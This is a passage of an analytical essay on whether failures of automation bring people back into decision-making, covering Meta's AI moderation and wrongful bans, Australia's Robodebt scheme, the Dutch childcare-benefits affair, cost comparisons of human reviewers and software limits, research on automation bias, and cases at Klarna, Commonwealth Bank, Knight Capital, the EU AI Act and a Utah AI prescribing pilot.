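Users who reach a person don't always reach someone with the authority to fix the problem. After losing her Instagram page, Ann Austin, who founded a platform for artists in Hamburg, paid for a Meta subscription that promised human support. She got through to someone once, but that person couldn't help and apparently had no power to restore the page.

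Some users did better with outside help. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Identity documents and messages to Meta staff didn't help, but she made progress once the *New York Times* stepped in. In October 2026 Meta apologised for banning the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, after the ban made headlines.

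The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found a similar problem for victims of abuse. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a permanent ban, the Board agreed that Meta was right to ban a man who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta had missed the threats when he posted them, and reviewed his posts together only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Human attention made the platform safer in this case, but most victims don't have contacts at Meta.

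The Board received more than 750 comments on the case. Many came from users who said that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for child exploitation content they had never posted, and that nobody seemed to have looked at their appeals. These users chose to write in and the Board didn't check their stories, so their comments are not evidence of how common wrongful bans are. The Board made more modest requests than the petition did. It asked for fair appeals in which users can give their reasons, with priority for human review in borderline cases, and wanted users to know when automation had played a part.

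The Oversight Board isn't opposed to automation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits of language models, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, as well as risks such as bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm. The Board is preparing guidance for the industry. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that other outsiders can't.

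People still decide some bans. On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board announced a case in which two users had reported an Instagram account for hateful conduct. A human reviewer found that its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. Meta disabled the account, which had posted nothing else. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) invites comments on how much context Meta should consider before banning someone over a profile. The account's name also contained a racial slur, so this ban is easier to defend than Hanson's, but Meta says a single element of a profile can sometimes be enough for a ban. A human reviewer applying that rule could make some of the same mistakes as software.

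### What moderation does to moderators

Returning this work to people can harm them, a risk mostly absent from the earlier cases. A reviewer may spend a shift looking at suicides, beheadings and the abuse of children. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. EFF, which wanted human review to return after the pandemic, acknowledged that moderators often work in precarious conditions without adequate protection from trauma.

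Facebook seemed to need human reviewers most for the worst material. In 2020, when the reviewers were away, removals of suicide content fell on both Facebook and Instagram, and removals of child exploitation content fell on Instagram. Meta now wants AI to take over "repetitive reviews of graphic content", and the Oversight Board counts it as a benefit that automation spares reviewers some of the psychological harm. Reducing that harm is a good reason to automate even if the software is no more accurate than people.

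Software can reduce the harm without replacing human judgement. Facebook already uses tools that recognise exact or near copies of banned images. If users upload a video 10,000 times, one reviewer may need to see it only once, because the tools can remove the other copies.

Automation can also move the harm to the people who label the examples a model learns from. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, cites a 2023 *Time* investigation into Kenyan contractors who earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier ChatGPT model. Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, and more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya lost their jobs. Workers can suffer from the content while companies need them, then lose their income afterwards. Better pay, shorter shifts and psychological care would address more of these harms than a promise to keep people involved.

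### Oscillation or steady rise

An oscillation would keep bringing people back to roughly the role they had before. The moves at Facebook and Meta look different once they are sorted by what drove them:

| Change | Direction | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Editors leave Trending, 2016 | More automation | Accusations of bias |
| Thousands of reviewers join, 2017–18 | More people and more automation | Failures to stop harmful content, and political pressure |
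| Reviewers go home, March 2020 | More automation | Pandemic |
| Reviewers return, 2020 | More people | Safer working arrangements and gaps in the software |
| Searches for minor violations stop, 2025 | Less automation | Wrongful removals and politics |
| Risk reviews, 2025 | More automation | Speed |
| Language models replace reviewers, 2026 | More automation | Accuracy, according to Meta; cost, according to insiders |

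Automation of moderation at Facebook and Meta has risen steadily, with interruptions. Software first took over most of the searching for content that broke the rules, and by mid-2020 Facebook found 95% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. Language models have since taken over many of the decisions about what to remove, and the argument in 2026 is mostly about appeals, the last stage. The hiring of reviewers in 2017 and 2018 is the best evidence for the view that failures bring people back. It lasted for years, and Meta started to reverse it only when it thought it had software that could do the reviewers' job. But Facebook also increased automation while it was hiring.

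Facebook turned to automation in 2016 in response to complaints about its human editors. In 2025, complaints about software led Meta to use less of it. When users complained about wrongful bans in 2026, Meta replied that newer software makes fewer mistakes.

Cost probably explains more of the latest change than Meta admits. The *Financial Times*' sources said that replacing reviewers would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's spending on AI, which Meta denies. A week before the March announcement, Reuters reported that Meta planned layoffs of 20% or more to offset that spending. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* reports that a spokesperson in Ireland called the story speculative. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May. However, the savings don't show that the accuracy figures are wrong, because a company can want to save money and also have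 better software.

Meta executives had planned a second round of job cuts for November as part of a wider plan to have AI do much of the staff's daily work. Reuters, in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reported that Meta stopped planning those cuts in May. By then employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity Meta had hoped for. Dropping the cuts saved some jobs, but it wasn't a response to bad moderation, and there is no sign that it returned any moderation decisions to people.

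Meta could fix much of the problem with wrongful bans without returning to human moderation generally. Someone with the power to restore accounts would need to read each appeal against a permanent ban, which, according to Meta's own policy, already happens.

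## Robodebt and the withdrawal of an automated scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of an official inquiry blaming a failure on the removal of people from a process. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid. For most of that time, software calculated the debts and sent the notices. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports 794,000 debts with no legal basis, raised against 526,000 people.

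### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records generally show only the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing that total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose, with simplified figures, that the full payment is $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight and keep the full payment, but lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above that. A woman works in a café from July to December, earning $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and claims no payments. The café then closes. From January to June she has no income, reports this correctly, and receives 13 payments of $500.

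1. The café's tax return shows that it paid her $26,000 during the financial year, which runs from July to June.
2. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight.
3. That is $850 above the limit, so the software decides that each payment should have been $425 lower, or $75.
4. Over the 13 fortnights when she received benefits, it calculates an overpayment of 13 × $425 = $5,525.
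5. A 10% penalty brings the bill to $6,077.50.

She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed.

If the café had reported that she worked from July to December, the software would have spread the $26,000 over only those months and found no debt. But the dates in the tax data were unreliable, and even correct dates don't help someone whose hours change from week to week. The department had a warning of this from its pilot, whose results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

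### The checks that disappeared

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years, and its officers had sometimes used averaging. But a mismatch used to be a reason for an officer to investigate.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what someone earned | An officer contacted the person, examined the file and could demand records from the employer | The person had to find the evidence, sometimes from five years earlier |
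| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic, unless the person supplied other figures that the department accepted |
| Deciding that a debt existed | An officer | Usually software |
| Number of debts | About 20,000 a year | About 20,000 a week |

An officer could have settled the woman's case in a few minutes by telephoning the café. In January 2017, a worker at Centrelink, the department's welfare service, told a journalist that staff weren't even allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided. The department called the worker's claims incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check.

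### How the scheme ended

Public criticism was intense by early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. People could challenge a debt at a tribunal, though only about one debt in 2,000 reached it. Carney reports that the tribunal ruled against the government about 210 times. The government didn't appeal any of these rulings, which came from private hearings and weren't published. An appeal would have led to a public ruling that could have invalidated the whole scheme, and the Royal Commission found that the government had avoided appeals for this reason.

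The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but didn't stop it either. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former senior official had intentionally misled that investigation, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

The decisive case came from Deanna Amato, who challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government announced it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November it agreed to court orders in her favour, accepting that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish her debt. BTW Media points out that because the government conceded, no judge ruled on the whole scheme after a contested trial.

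The government withdrew only part of the automation. It stopped using averages as proof of a debt, but the department and the tax office continued to match their records.

In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt that relied on averaging. It repaid or wrote off $1.751 billion, including refunds of $746 million to about 381,000 people. That November it settled a class action for $112 million, on the day the trial was due to start.

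Lawyers later challenged that settlement as inadequate, using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of 2026. In September, parliament passed a law to exempt the compensation from tax and prevent it from reducing anyone's benefits.

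### What the Royal Commission blamed

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It criticised ministers' drive for savings and the officials who had concealed doubts about the scheme's legality. It also said that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

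The recommendations are more cautious than those findings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) lists 57, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. The first is that the government should consider a consistent legal framework, and that people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works, while independent experts should have access to the rules and algorithms. The second is that the government should consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Neither requires a person to approve a debt before the department sends it, although the report said that human oversight would be ideal in social security, in some cases with a person making the final decision.

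The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and rejected the last, which concerned the secrecy of cabinet documents. By late 2024 it said that Services Australia, as the department is now called, had carried out 25 of the 26 recommendations assigned to it. Progress on the wider reforms has been less even:

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish important first-level tribunal rulings | A new tribunal has had the power to do so since 2024 |
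| Revive a council that reviews government decision-making | Done in 2024 |
| Require officials to help the Ombudsman's investigations | Law passed in 2025 |
| Create a legal framework for automated decisions | Government promised in July 2026 to develop one |
| Audit automated decisions | Still in progress in March 2026 |
| Restore the six-year limit on recovering old debts | Not done, according to the Australian Greens, a rival party |

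The government has therefore done more to help people challenge bad decisions than to control the software that makes them. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney complains that staff have little capacity to override new automated tools in aged care and disability support.

Other welfare software has operated unlawfully since Robodebt ended. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the employment department had failed to bring its automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments into line with legislation. That December, the department promised that public servants would always be "involved" in decisions to penalise people. This could restore real human authority, but an official who only clicks through a list of penalties would also be "involved". Carney thinks the government has given too little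 detail about its plans to justify much optimism.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people stayed in the process, but the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, still wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model, trained on past applications, to estimate how likely each new one was to contain errors. For several years, one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

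The model sent the applications with the highest scores to officials, but it didn't decide whether anyone owed money. The officials checked the applications by hand and couldn't see why the model had chosen them. Parents then had to prove their entitlement, often without knowing what was supposed to be wrong. A missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare fees could lead to a demand to repay a whole year's benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that had arranged the childcare, so the model wasn't the cause of every case.

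The highest administrative court accepted these all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. The authorities then abandoned them, and by the end of 2020 the tax authority had stopped using the model. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair that December, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The benefit itself continued, and computers still handled much of its administration.

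### Was automation to blame, or the policy?

Some people think the Royal Commission's emphasis on automation is misplaced. BTW Media argues that Robodebt's decisive defect predated the software, because a yearly total never proved what someone earned in a given fortnight. The scheme's first version relied more on staff, who also used averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* says that the online system changed how the department established the facts, but not the method of calculation. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, go further and call the bureaucratic process "malign", intended directly or indirectly to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients.

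The Dutch affair supports this reading, since officials enforced a cruel rule themselves. It also suggests that requiring an official's approval would not have protected the café worker if that official had orders to accept income averages.

But the policy doesn't explain the scale. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, officers would have needed about 40 years to raise 794,000 debts. Making the policy lawful wouldn't necessarily have made it accurate, either. If parliament had changed the law to allow averaging, the café worker would have received the same bill and lost her best argument against it. The law seems to explain why the debts were invalid, and automation without investigation seems to explain how the department could issue so many.

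### Why the governments withdrew

Illegality was decisive in Australia. Carney doubts that, under the safeguards of the time, a similar but lawful scheme would have ended without a change of government. In the Netherlands, illegality mattered later and less clearly. The courts had upheld the harshest part of the policy for years, and the data protection regulator ruled against the use of nationality only after the affair had become a scandal. Even an unlawful scheme may not be withdrawn, because a government can change the law. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, the Australian government introduced legislation in 2025 to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than $4 billion of welfare debts.

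Australia and the Netherlands both had identifiable victims, whose stories made the harm hard to dismiss as a technical problem. The Royal Commission linked Robodebt to suicides. But victims had been speaking publicly for nearly three years before Australia stopped Robodebt, and Dutch parents also fought for years. Amato's story had more effect because she had a lawyer and a court case that could expose the flaw in everyone else's debt.

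Courts helped end Robodebt, but they helped keep the Dutch policy going until 2019. The public inquiries came too late to explain either withdrawal. Australia's Royal Commission began almost three years after the government stopped using income averaging, and the Dutch inquiry reported when the tax authority was already changing its approach. The inquiries had more influence on compensation and on who took the blame.

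Neither government had a competitor that would gain if it withdrew its scheme. A warehouse that stops using its robots may lose orders to one that keeps them, but no competitor could take over Australia's welfare debts. The lack of competition probably made withdrawal easier, but it can't have triggered the withdrawals, because the governments had no competitors while the schemes were running either. It also protected the schemes, since welfare recipients can't take their claims to a more careful government. Officials also faced a pressure much like competition, because ministers wanted savings and judged Robodebt by how much it seemed to recover.

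The court case removed the government's financial incentive to keep the scheme. Once the government accepted that averaging couldn't prove a debt, it would probably have to refund any new debts it collected that way, so the scheme could no longer save money. The scheme was also easy to switch off because it sent out debt notices, not payments that people relied on. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had to keep paying childcare benefits to parents who relied on them while it dropped the model and the harshest repayment demands.

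## Whether competition rewards firms that keep people in charge

The Australian and Dutch governments had no competitors, but most firms that automate do. The argument that failures bring people back depends on competition rewarding the firms that keep people in charge. For a failure to have that effect, four things have to be true:

1. People trace the loss to missing human oversight.
2. Someone overseeing the system would have prevented it.
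3. That person costs less than an automated safeguard that works equally well.
4. Rival firms notice and draw the same conclusion.

A failure can badly hurt a firm without meeting all four. In its order, the SEC attributed much of Knight Capital's loss to missing automatic limits, so another broker reading the order would mostly learn to install them.

### A reviewer against a software limit

Suppose a wholesaler uses software to order stock from its suppliers. Each year there is a 10% chance that the software places a disastrous order and loses the company $10 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. The company could hire reviewers to check every large order, or it could add a limit on the size of orders. These figures are invented:

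| | Reviewers | Software limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures prevented | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $600,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Cost per year | $300,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Net benefit per year | $300,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |

The reviewers prevent more failures, but the limit is the better buy. Adding reviewers to the limit gains the company nothing, even if they and the limit fail independently. The reviewers are the better choice only if

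p × L × (r − s) > C − K

where p is the yearly chance of failure, L is the loss, r and s are the shares of failures that the reviewers and the limit prevent, and C and K are their yearly costs. Here the left side is $100,000 and the right side is $250,000. Any one of these changes would tip the balance towards the reviewers:

- They prevent more than 75% of failures.
- They cost less than $150,000 a year.
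- The limit prevents less than 35% of failures.
- The chance of failure is above 25% a year, or the loss is above $25 million.

A bigger loss strengthens the case for reviewers only if they prevent more failures than the limit does. If both prevent 50%, the limit is the better investment even when the loss would be disastrous, because it costs less. The most realistic case for reviewers is probably a failure the limit can't detect, such as the software ordering a normal quantity of something nobody wants.

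The result also depends on who pays for the failure. If suppliers and customers bear half the loss, the reviewers' net benefit to the company falls to zero, while the limit is still worth $200,000 a year. The limit's lead also grows with the number of orders, because the same limit can check any number of them. If the company bears the whole loss and places twice as many orders, and this doubles both the chance of failure and the number of reviewers it needs, the lead grows from $150,000 to $350,000.

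People do better when they check very little. Suppose a manager reviews only the 50 riskiest orders a year, which takes $10,000 of her time, and those orders include half of all failures. If she catches 60% of those failures, adding her review to the limit avoids another $150,000 of expected losses. Citigroup similarly requires a senior desk head to approve orders with no price limit. A company in this position has a commercial reason to automate most of its checks and keep a person for a few decisions.

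### Whether overseers catch the errors

The wholesaler's reviewers were assumed to stop 60% of failures. Real reviewers may do much worse, and they can also overrule software that was right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

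People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In two of the tasks they describe, adding a person to the AI had opposite effects on accuracy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, making four more errors per 100 reviews than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software.

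In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small. Still, almost none of these studies were in the earlier review, so the agreement between the two reviews is fairly strong evidence.

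This weakens the case that human oversight is a commercial advantage. A firm that already uses AI will compare a supervised system with the same system unsupervised, and as the software improves, a reviewer will make the average result worse on more tasks. But these experiments mostly measure ordinary performance, and the wholesaler cares about one terrible order in ten years. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth paying if she catches that order, though research on automation complacency suggests she might miss it.

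Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews the evidence on government software and concludes that the vast majority of it suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. He also argues that rules requiring oversight give agencies a false sense of security about adopting software and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm it does. This objection would apply even if a few reviewers did well.

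The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a newer randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI that sometimes made wrong suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Companies influence how much effort a correction takes because they design the screens. If a reviewer can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, she will probably approve more bad orders.

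An AI's mistakes can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested different ways of overseeing an AI, it is also hard to design help for people who know that the AI is usually right but sometimes wrong.

However, some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks that fit their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested people paid for small online jobs, on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find the bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.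 Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but the 2026 review also found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

The wholesaler might well get 60% from an experienced buyer who knows the products and has time to think, but it is much less likely to get that from a temp who clicks through hundreds of orders a day. The experienced buyer is paid more, so it is harder for her to cost less than the software limit.

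### Losing faith in software after a mistake

Firms might return to people even where people perform worse than algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's.

People who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the person. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

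This can follow automation bias, although the two seem to conflict. People may trust software too much until they notice it making a mistake, and too little afterwards. If customers react like this to a public failure, a firm could gain by offering them a person instead of software, whether or not that person makes fewer mistakes.

A little control may be enough to overcome this effect, though. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A company that wants to keep its software after a failure could therefore regain people's trust by letting them make small adjustments, without returning any important decision to them.

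Both papers describe individuals making forecasts. A company with shareholders, contracts and a large investment in software might behave differently, but at least two such companies did go back to people.

### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He said customers would always be able to reach a human, and Klarna was recruiting.

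Klarna's retreat was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that Klarna had two new freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson told her that the company was "very much still AI-first". A week later, Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, reported Siemiatkowski as saying that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work. By then, the chatbot was doing the work of about 800 people. The trade publication CX Dive (2025) reported that the figure was 853 by November and that Klarna said it had saved $60 million.

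Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell by about 10% per active user between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Total spending rose from $42 million to $50 million, but the number of active users rose by 32%, so the increase in spending doesn't show that the chatbot failed.

Klarna seems to have maintained its promise of a human option. In a later interview summarised by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski described human contact as a "VIP experience" and said Klarna was recruiting agents from among its customers. He also expected Klarna's total headcount to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030. In November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users an AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns.

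Klarna's customers may therefore reward it for employing people they can talk to, but not for having people oversee the chatbot. The new agents take the more complicated questions, and nobody has said that they approve the chatbot's answers or can stop it. Returning those questions to people is a small retreat from automation, and the chatbot's share of the work stayed at about two-thirds.

### Commonwealth Bank reverses 45 job cuts

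In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

The bank reversed the decision in August. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 workers and let them choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving with a payout.

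If the union is right about the calls, the bot couldn't do the job, and its failure led the bank to return the work to people. But the pressure to admit the failure came from workers. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* credits weeks of campaigning and a dispute before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. There is no sign that the bank was losing customers to a rival with more staff.

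Nobody appears to have reported whether the 45 jobs still exist, but the bank has continued to cut others. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) cites a union count of more than 1,000 jobs cut that year by September, many of them in technology. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. It was also using an AI agent to direct retail customers to support, and planned to extend it to other parts of its business.

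The reversal was national news, so the bank's rivals would have known about it, but they didn't respond by keeping more staff. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that Australia's four big banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. Many banking jobs went overseas, so the total doesn't measure automation, but it suggests that the reversal had little effect on the other banks.

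Executives may pay more attention to what their rivals adopt than to what goes wrong. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova cites, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected.

That could change if directors had to pay for bad decisions themselves. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee that questioned the banks in November 2026, has asked whether directors' insurance will cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences. Without that cover, directors would have a strong reason to be careful, but they could still decide that the careful choice is better software.

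### Who took over Knight Capital

Knight Capital is a better test of market punishment, because its mistake nearly destroyed it and it merged with Getco within a year.

Getco was a high-speed trading firm that also depended on algorithms. In 2017 another high-speed trading firm, Virtu Financial, bought the merged company. Knight had controlled its software badly and lost out to competitors, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but its business passed to firms that were also heavily automated. A broker that insisted on human approval would have been far too slow to take over Knight's customers.

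One merger can't show what competition usually does. It does show that firms can fail for automating carelessly without the survivors automating less.

### When the law requires a person

Where competition doesn't reward oversight, a law can require it. If every firm has to employ reviewers, none of them can undercut the others by getting rid of theirs. The wholesaler's reviewers would still cost $300,000 a year, but its competitors would have to pay for reviewers too.

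Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

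No one can yet say how well this works. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Supporters of mandatory oversight can point to airlines, which still have to keep two pilots at the controls although one would be cheaper. Amazon, by contrast, could end its temporary code reviews whenever it liked. A legal requirement can keep a person in place through years when nothing goes wrong and a firm is most tempted to save money by removing them. The bird experiment suggests that human oversight can be very useful if the person knows the subject better than the software does.

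Critics reply that a firm can obey the rule and get almost no useful oversight from it. An inspector can easily check that a reviewer exists, but not whether she was paying attention. Firms would then compete to comply at the lowest cost, and a firm whose reviewers spent ten seconds on each case would beat one whose reviewers spent ten minutes. The rule would create the false sense of security that Green describes, and the firm could blame the reviewer when the software went wrong.

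I think the critics are right about rules that only require a person to be present. A better rule would have regulators test the reviewers. Airports already do something like this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. A lender could mix loan applications with known errors into its reviewers' normal work and report how many they caught. Rushed reviews would then lower the reported figures, and firms would have to compete on the cost of effective oversight.

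Utah is trying a rule that reduces human approval on a schedule. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Approval gate |
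| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Monitoring |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Monitoring of a sample |

Driverless-car companies removed their safety drivers in a similar order. They supervised every trip at first and later only helped from a distance. An advantage of the Utah plan is that everyone knows in advance when the checks will shrink. Physicians also approve every case only for a short time, which ends before approval fatigue is likely to become serious.

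However, the first stage can't detect rare mistakes. If physicians find nothing wrong with 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without a mistake, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. From the second stage onwards, they may find a mistake only after the patient has started the treatment.

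Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. That limit probably protects patients more than the weekly sample will, because it rules out the most dangerous prescriptions whether or not a physician is checking.
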